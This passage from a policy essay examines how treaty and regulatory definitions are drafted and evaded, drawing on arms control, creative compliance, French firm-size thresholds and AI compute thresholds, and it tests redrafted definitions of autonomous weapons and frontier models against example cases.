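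Treaties may work the same way, because governments choose what they sign. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's *depth* by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed warhead numbers to grow by 50 to 70 percent, and its limits fitted both sides' existing plans. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s required much more, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded a 33,000-ton limit by almost 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced.

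A good compliance record is therefore little evidence that a definition is adequate. China could obey its proposed ban perfectly without changing any weapons programme. A treaty's shallowness is also harder to notice when it comes from a definition than from a number. Anyone can see that a 2 percent tariff cut is small, but a reader has to work through five conditions to discover that a "ban" covers almost nothing.

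Governments that expect weak enforcement may sensibly agree only to commitments that each would keep anyway, so a shallow treaty need not come from bad faith. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and can each gain by cheating on a joint cut. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

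Drafters also have to consider how many states will join. Suppose ten states hold equal arsenals of autonomous weapons, and a broader definition attracts fewer parties:

| Share of systems the definition covers | Parties | Share of all systems restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 of 10 | 24% |
| 40% | 7 of 10 | 28% |
| 5% | 10 of 10 | 5% |

In this example, the middle definition restricts the most weapons, and the one that everyone accepts restricts the fewest. That ranking depends on which states join. If one state holds 55 percent of the weapons and the other nine hold 5 percent each, the 40 percent definition restricts only 14 percent of all weapons when seven small states sign. The 80 percent definition restricts 52 percent if its three parties include the large state, and 12 percent if they don't.

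This is the best argument for conceding something to a major power. The argument fails when the definition covers nothing that anyone has or wants, because the treaty would then restrict nothing even if every state joined. The table also treats all systems as equally harmful, so a definition covering only 5 percent of systems could be worth having if those systems did most of the damage.

### Rules, standards and creative compliance

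Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act, while a judge or regulator settles a standard's content afterwards. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a rule, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit conduct that happens often. But they tend to cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

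A party that wants little restriction can get it through either a rule or a standard. With a rule, it must win the argument during drafting, but it can accept a demanding standard if it secures the power to interpret it later, as the Pentagon does for human judgment.

Rules are also easier to work around. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the sociologist McBarnet (2001) uses "creative compliance" for what Buzas calls evasion, which is obeying the letter of a law while defeating its policy. She found that rigid definitions and thresholds are particularly useful for doing this, because they show exactly what to avoid. To close a gap that let banks escape payroll charges by paying bonuses in shares, the UK extended the charges to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Employers switched to fine wine, which has a clear price but wasn't traded on a recognised exchange.

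British company law of the 1980s shows that an alternative definition offers no protection if people can avoid every branch of it. A parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its accounts if it owned more than half of the subsidiary's equity or controlled who sat on its board. McBarnet describes how companies avoided both conditions:

- The parent held half the shares, and its bank held the other half.
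- Each of them appointed half of the directors.
- The parent's directors had two votes each, and the bank's had one.

The parent did not own a majority of the new company or control the composition of its board, but it won every vote. It could then use the new company for risky borrowing that the parent's shareholders would not see in the accounts. Well-known companies did this routinely until Parliament rewrote the test in 1989. McBarnet adds that such schemes often succeed because nobody challenges them, and that a company that loses in court has only lost a legal argument and avoids the stigma of fraud.

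### French firms with 49 employees

Some of the best measurements of how regulated parties respond to a threshold come from studies of French labour law. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and focuses on about 200,000 manufacturers.

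The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. In France there was a bulge just below 50 employees, a gap just above it, and fewer large firms than a smooth decline would produce. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 the following year, while only 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of those with 52 stayed the same size. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the size of the distortion that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could adjust freely.

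Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found a different response in the same firms. The bulge at 49 appears in the tax records, where firms declare their own headcount, but not in headcounts rebuilt from individual payroll records. The share of firms that declared too few workers jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, and firms with 51 tended to leave out two. The share with an active works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent where the *declared* headcount passed 49, which suggests that a firm's duties depended on its declared headcount rather than its actual one.

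Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, because France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and firms near the threshold also invested more per worker, which they had no reason to fake. The payroll evidence is stronger on headcount, since firms risk heavy fines for a false payroll record but almost nothing for a false headcount on a tax form. That evidence also weakens the estimate of the economic cost, which assumes that firms really stayed small.

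Either way, thousands of firms responded to the exact number in the law. AI developers have a similar opportunity, because they estimate their own training compute and the European Commission accepts figures accurate to within 30 percent. There are far fewer AI developers, so regulators can watch each one more closely. But few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot yet check whether models cluster just below 10²⁵ FLOP.

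### Other explanations for a narrow text

Some disputes over scope come from real disagreement, and even confusion, about the effect of the wording. In Geneva on 1 September 2026, Belgium wanted a wide definition but opposed the words "the moment of engagement", which would have made it wider. The United Nations transcript also shows that Norway, which had called the draft a step backwards, accepted much of the same structure after the chair's explanations and long talks during a break. Governments that simply followed their interests would not have made Belgium's mistake or changed their minds as Norway did.

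Parties sometimes choose narrow definitions because compliance with broader ones would be hard to verify. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions for this reason. But verification doesn't explain China's condition that an autonomous weapon evolve beyond "human expectations", which no inspector could observe.

Drafters may also choose ambiguous words to keep talks going. On 1 September the chair said he had purposely avoided words such as "must" and "should" in a new sentence on control. He had also put "control" before "human judgment" at the request of several delegations. The United States welcomed this because the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and it noted that weapons have had automated measures of control for decades. Greece accepted the same phrase because it took it to mean that humans would exercise the control.

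Both governments could therefore sign, each with its own reading. Neither deceived the other, since they had explained their views in the same room. But a member of the public cannot tell from the phrase that the parties disagree about whether a machine can do the controlling.

The most hopeful explanation is that parties choose a narrow text as a first step. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, first covered eight chemicals. Downs and colleagues classed the early protocol as shallow, because most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it. The parties added more substances in 1990, 1992, 1999 and 2016, and the treaty now covers nearly 100. The 2016 amendment added chemicals that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. Widening the protocol became easier over time because it requires regular scientific reviews and chemical companies had substitutes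 to sell.

The parties to Protocol III on incendiary weapons have kept the words "primarily designed" in its definition for 46 years, despite repeated evidence of burns from white phosphorus. A few governments have blocked even a proposal for dedicated talks. Consensus does not rule out widening, since the CCW parties extended the treaty to civil wars in 2001. But a promise to widen a text later is more credible when the treaty schedules a review and no single party can veto the result. The Geneva description of autonomous weapons leaves room for later changes to its scope, but any change within the CCW would also need consensus.

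## Writing definitions that keep their coverage

Because a narrow text may stay unchanged for decades, drafters have to protect a definition's coverage while writing it. They can choose wording that is hard to narrow and create institutions that update the text as technology changes. Both approaches can fail, so drafters should also test a definition on specific systems before adopting it.

### Capability tests and alternative conditions

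President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a capability test as well as a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), quotes the test, which covered a large, broadly trained model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. The developer's safeguards and stated purpose did not take a model out of scope.

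Evaluators can apply such a test only to a finished model. The word "easily" is also imprecise, since a change that takes a specialist one day may be beyond most users.

Drafters can strengthen a purpose-based test by pairing it with a test of use. The ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that the presence of people triggers them. This ban would still cover a weapon that a manufacturer built to target vehicles if an army then used it to hunt soldiers. The word "used" helps less with a ban on production, because at that stage nobody has used the weapon.

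Replacing "and" with "or" can change a restriction just as much. The 1977 ENMOD convention bans manipulating natural processes as a weapon if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Additional Protocol I, from the same year, bans methods of warfare expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. Severe damage to one small valley could meet ENMOD's test but not the protocol's, which requires all three conditions.

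California's vetoed SB 1047 narrowed its definition of a covered model within a few months by replacing an "or" with an "and". The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, *or* one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. After objections from industry, the final version replaced the second condition with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. If one developer later matched the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024 using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another spent $90 million on a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the May version would cover both models and the final version would cover neither.

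A definition that requires only one of several conditions still fails if companies can avoid all of them, as British companies did with their accounts, or if one condition is far too broad, as in the bill that would ban chatbots able to deceive. Lawyers may also interpret the definition as requiring more than one condition. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of the listed conditions. But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present "systemic risk" as a separate article defines it. If courts agreed, the Commission would have to prove more than high-impact capabilities. Drafters could prevent this by stating that any one condition is sufficient.

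### Default coverage and measurable exclusions

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose. The US Toxic Substances Control Act also covers new chemicals by default. According to LawAI, a company needs a licence to manufacture any "new chemical substance", meaning one missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. Legislators therefore did not have to predict which chemicals would be dangerous. LawAI suggests that an AI law could similarly keep a model in the "frontier" category until regulators understand models of its kind.

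It is harder to establish whether two AI models are the same than whether two chemical samples are the same compound. Developers release many versions of one model, and a small amount of further training can remove its safeguards. A regulator would have to review every version or decide which differences matter, which raises the problem of definition again.

Default coverage also makes the wording of exclusions more important. The cluster munitions convention's exclusion works because an engineer can check each condition and each one reduces the danger to civilians. The cost condition in SB 1047's final version also used a number, $100 million, but it depended on cloud prices rather than danger. A state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the cost figure.

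### Related models, presumptions and circumvention

A developer can avoid a threshold by dividing the work among several models or stages of training. The final version of SB 1047 addressed this by also covering a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that Biden's order, unlike the AI Act, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

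Adding up compute across stages helps only if the reported figures are accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check a total or confirm that a company has disclosed every relevant training run.

A rebuttable presumption, like the AI Act's at 10²⁵ FLOP, keeps doubtful models in scope while their developers, who hold the evidence, make their case for exclusion. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence, which limits repeated challenges. However, Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is inferior to the most advanced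 ones. This is a weakness, because a model that can help to make a weapon might leave the scope when its rivals improve.

Drafters can add an anti-circumvention clause to cover schemes that nobody foresaw. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 places duties on the largest online platforms, and under Article 13 companies may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get around its size thresholds. An AI law could apply the same rule to a developer that splits one training run between two subsidiaries. But the clause covers only a split made "in order to" circumvent the thresholds. A company can usually offer a business reason, so the regulator again has to prove purpose.

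### Broad definitions with graded duties

Drafters can also reduce the pressure for a narrow definition by setting different duties for the systems a broad one covers. In a working paper of November 2025, 42 CCW parties endorsed a "two-tier" approach to autonomous weapons, which bans some and restricts the design and use of others. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS followed this structure, with one broad definition, a ban on using weapons that can never comply with IHL, and conditions for the rest. A government that wanted to keep its ship defences had no need to seek a narrower definition, because a supervised ship gun could meet the conditions.

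The two-tier approach moves the dispute from the definition to the duties. In Geneva, delegations kept the definition broad but weakened the duties. The week after they adopted the report, Austria complained at a United Nations meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

Parties can also record what they meant. ENMOD's negotiators agreed on understandings of its three terms, including that "widespread" meant an area of several hundred square kilometres. The chair's statement in Geneva that capability governs the whole definition serves the same purpose, though its legal weight is uncertain. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider an agreement that all parties made in connection with a treaty's conclusion, but it treats drafting history only as a supplementary aid. Any delegation can put its own reading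 on the record, as Turkey did minutes after the chair spoke. Negotiators who rely on an understanding should therefore have the parties adopt it together with the treaty.

### Keeping a definition current

In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. LawAI describes how ordinary computers soon reached the limit, so the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Later the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Compute thresholds for AI may also be becoming obsolete. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined nearly every major AI regulation's reliance on pre-training.

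A regulator needs the power to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. SB 1047 would have let an agency change only the number of FLOP. The European Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, and it can designate a particular model without amending the rules.

American law makes it harder to give agencies the power to update definitions. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included those of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, but the court upheld the rule because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that duty in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. LawAI concludes that Congress should explicitly authorise an agency to define "frontier model" and to update the definition. Even with that authority, consulting the public and issuing a rule takes several months to several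 years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a threshold chosen at the start of a two-year process would be nine times too high by the end.

A fixed schedule for updating definitions can prevent delay and limit an agency's discretion. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) notes concerns that agencies with the power to make these updates might lack the expertise or extend their powers far beyond what legislators intended. It recommends periodic reviews with set procedures and timelines. Drafters should also decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under SB 1047, the original threshold would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one.

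Regulators also need the facts to classify a model. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also demand access to the models themselves, and draft rules set out how it would obtain access and choose independent experts for evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. But the evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

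### Who could capture these institutions

If a definition can be updated, companies could use that power to narrow it. France and Germany have already asked for a higher EU threshold to help their own developers, and a regulator could agree to one in the name of keeping up with technology. A useful safeguard would be to require published test results showing that the models the definition would no longer cover lack dangerous abilities.

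Capture can also happen indirectly. A small evaluation unit depends on providers for information about their own models, and many of the outside experts who could correct it work for AI companies, have worked for them or may want to. Disclosing interests and rotating the experts both help, but a rule excluding everyone with industry ties might leave few qualified people.

The government that enforces the rules may also misuse its discretion. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, a few months after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The timing does not prove retaliation, but a secret threshold makes the suspicion hard to dispel. Public criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit such abuse.

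The simplest form of capture in a treaty is a veto on updates. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents any one party from vetoing changes to its lists of chemicals. A proposed change takes effect if no party objects within 90 days, and if one does, the conference of member states can still adopt it by a two-thirds majority. Any update to a definition in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), by contrast, would need consensus.

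### Redrafting a weapon definition

The ban that China proposed in 2022 covers only weapons with all five listed features. Testing a replacement requires a list of weapons, which drafters should fix first so that they cannot choose examples to suit the draft. This list has four weapons that a ban should cover:

- *Russia's V2U drone*, which can reportedly choose and attack targets where jamming prevents anyone from calling it off.
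- *A fence turret* that fires at anything moving in its zone, so it would shoot a child as readily as a soldier.
- *A sentry gun* that recognises and shoots enemy soldiers, but may not recognise a surrender. A guard can switch it off.
- *A self-retraining drone* that learns in combat and adds new kinds of target without approval. Its operator can recall it.

Four other weapons should be outside the ban. A person chooses the target of a homing missile, an artillery shell or a remotely piloted drone, and a crew watches while the Phalanx gun fires at incoming missiles. Two cases are doubtful. Israel's Harpy attacks only radars, but nobody chooses which radar it attacks, and a munition sent after a tank convoy may arrive long after its operator last saw the tanks. Other negotiators might classify some of these weapons differently.

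Changing "and" to "or" is not enough. If any one of China's five features sufficed, a lethal payload alone would bring in all ten weapons. A better draft keeps one condition that every banned weapon must meet and makes the dangerous features alternatives:

> No one may make or use a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has chosen, if (a) in the conditions its users face, nobody can call it off before it attacks; (b) it attacks whatever it detects, without distinguishing targets from other people and objects; or (c) it can change the kinds of target it attacks without a person's approval.

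This draft still misses the sentry gun, which a guard can switch off, which distinguishes soldiers and which does not learn. None of China's five features concerns attacks on people as such. The final draft therefore adds the ICRC's test as a fourth alternative:

> (d) the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers it, or its target profile represents people.

The final draft also defines a person as having chosen a target if they identified that object, or a formation it belongs to, no more than one hour before the attack.

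| Weapon | Should the ban cover it? | All five features | Any one feature | Conditions (a) to (c) | Final draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fence turret | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentry gun | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-retraining drone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homing missile | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Artillery shell | No | No | Yes | No | No |
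| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Phalanx gun | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harpy | Doubtful | No | Yes | If nobody can recall it | If nobody can recall it |
| Munition sent after a convoy | Doubtful | No | Yes | Unclear | Only after one hour, if nobody can recall it |
| **Errors on the eight clear cases** | | **4** | **4** | **1** | **0** |

The first two definitions make the same number of errors, but one covers too much and the other too little. The final draft has a perfect score partly because its author could see the list, so it needs a test on a case that wasn't there. Naval mines meet the base condition if, as the ICRC holds, mines are simple autonomous weapons, and most can't be recalled once laid. The draft would therefore ban them, although a 1907 Hague convention only restricts their use. Negotiators who did not intend this could add an exclusion with measurable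 conditions, such as a device that disarms the mine after a fixed period.

The one-hour limit is arbitrary, and a commander could restart the hour by looking at the convoy again. The rule should encourage this, because a fresh look may show that the tanks have joined civilian traffic.

### Redrafting a "frontier model" definition

Many voluntary commitments work roughly like this invented one:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer will publish a safety report. A frontier model is one that, in the developer's judgement, matches or exceeds the most advanced models.

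A redraft can add a compute presumption, a capability route and internal use:

> A model is covered if (a) its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including the training of any model from the same corporate group that it was built on or distilled from, unless the regulator accepts evidence that it falls short of every level in (b); or (b) it reaches a level set by the regulator for help with cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, or automation of AI research. The developer must publish a safety report before it gives outsiders access to a covered model or uses the model for any work other than testing it, whichever comes first.

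The table also includes a simple compute threshold that applies only on release. All the models are invented except ESM3, the protein-design model.

| Model | Should the rule cover it? | Self-applied definition | 10²⁵ FLOP on release | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model on sale, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger model in internal use only, 4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
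| Open-weight model just behind the leader, 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small model skilled at hacking, 8 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No | Yes, through (b) |
| Strong distilled model, 5 × 10²⁴, with a parent of 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| University chatbot, 2 × 10²³ | No | No | No | No |
| Speech transcriber, 10²⁴ | No | No | No | No |
| Inefficiently trained weak model, 2 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes | No, after rebuttal |
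| ESM3, about 10²⁴ | Doubtful | No | No | Only if it reaches a level in (b) |
| **Errors on the eight clear cases** | | **4** | **4** | **0** |

Replacing the developer's judgement with a compute threshold does not change the number of errors. The threshold correctly adds the open-weight model but wrongly adds the weak one, and it still misses three models that should be in scope.

The redraft's score of zero assumes that somebody tests the small hacking model. That model was trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer has no duty to test it, and the redraft might miss it in practice. The regulator could require a short standard test for every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. This would cover training runs that cost about $56,000, so the test would have to be cheap.

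The capability route matters for specialised models such as ESM3. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3 as such a model even though it is below the EU threshold. The redraft would settle ESM3's status by testing whether it gives meaningful help with a biological weapon.

The redraft has at least two other weaknesses:

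- *Small distilled models.* Condition (a) presumes that every model distilled from a large parent is covered. A company that made 20 phone-sized models from one frontier model would have to rebut the presumption 20 times, unless the regulator accepted a joint filing.
- *Software built around a model.* The redraft misses systems such as the automated researcher, which need no new training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers individual models a poor target for regulation, because capabilities and risks increasingly depend on the surrounding software and the computing power used to run them.

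*Frontier AI Auditing* avoids the second problem by defining frontier AI as "models and systems" no more than a year behind the state of the art. Adding "or system" to the redraft would cover the automated researcher, but it would also cover many companies that build products on other companies' models. Those companies would need a lighter duty, such as testing only what their own software adds.

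### The costs of broader coverage

Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk. A fixed compute threshold will impose this tax on more developers as training runs grow. She proposes instead that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

Drafters can accept more false inclusions when a definition triggers a reporting duty than when it triggers a ban. Suppose a safety report costs $1 million and a law requires reports on 200 harmless models a year. The $200 million would be worth spending if the law prevented at least one $1 billion loss every five years. If a ban wrongly covered a useful model, people would lose everything the model could have done for them.

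Over-inclusion also uses up regulators' time. Even the low forecast of 103 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 would mean about three models for each of the EU unit's 36 staff to monitor. Rebuttals help only if the staff can process them quickly.

A broader definition may also reduce the number of signatures. Russia and Israel would be unlikely to accept a ban that could cover the V2U and Harpy. But weaker wording does not guarantee agreement either. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused even the word "negotiate" at the November Review Conference, and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Drafters could put the definition and some reporting duties in a general agreement, and the bans in optional protocols. Reluctant governments might then accept the definition and some scrutiny, though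 probably not the bans that matter most.

Companies reasonably object to unclear rules. According to LawAI, if companies can't tell whether a rule applies, some will spend too much on compliance and others will break the rule by accident. An open-ended capability test and a regulator's power to designate models add to this uncertainty. The compute presumption reduces it, because a developer can calculate before training whether its model starts inside or outside the scope. New thresholds could also apply only to models whose training starts after a notice period. Designation has to work faster, because it is meant to catch models that already exist. Fair procedure can partly compensate for this. For example, the Commission must hear a provider before fining it, according to EUR-Lex.

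Verification problems are the hardest to reduce. The better weapon definition depends on how software chooses targets, which an inspector cannot see from the outside. A ban on use is somewhat easier to enforce than a ban on possession, because investigators can sometimes examine wreckage and records after an attack. The model redraft requires regulators to know about unreleased models, and today they would learn of most of them only from the developers. Laws can require records of large training runs and internal use, protect employees who report omissions, and penalise false statements. These measures would not catch every hidden model, but regulators have no reason to look for hidden models if the definition leaves out internal use.
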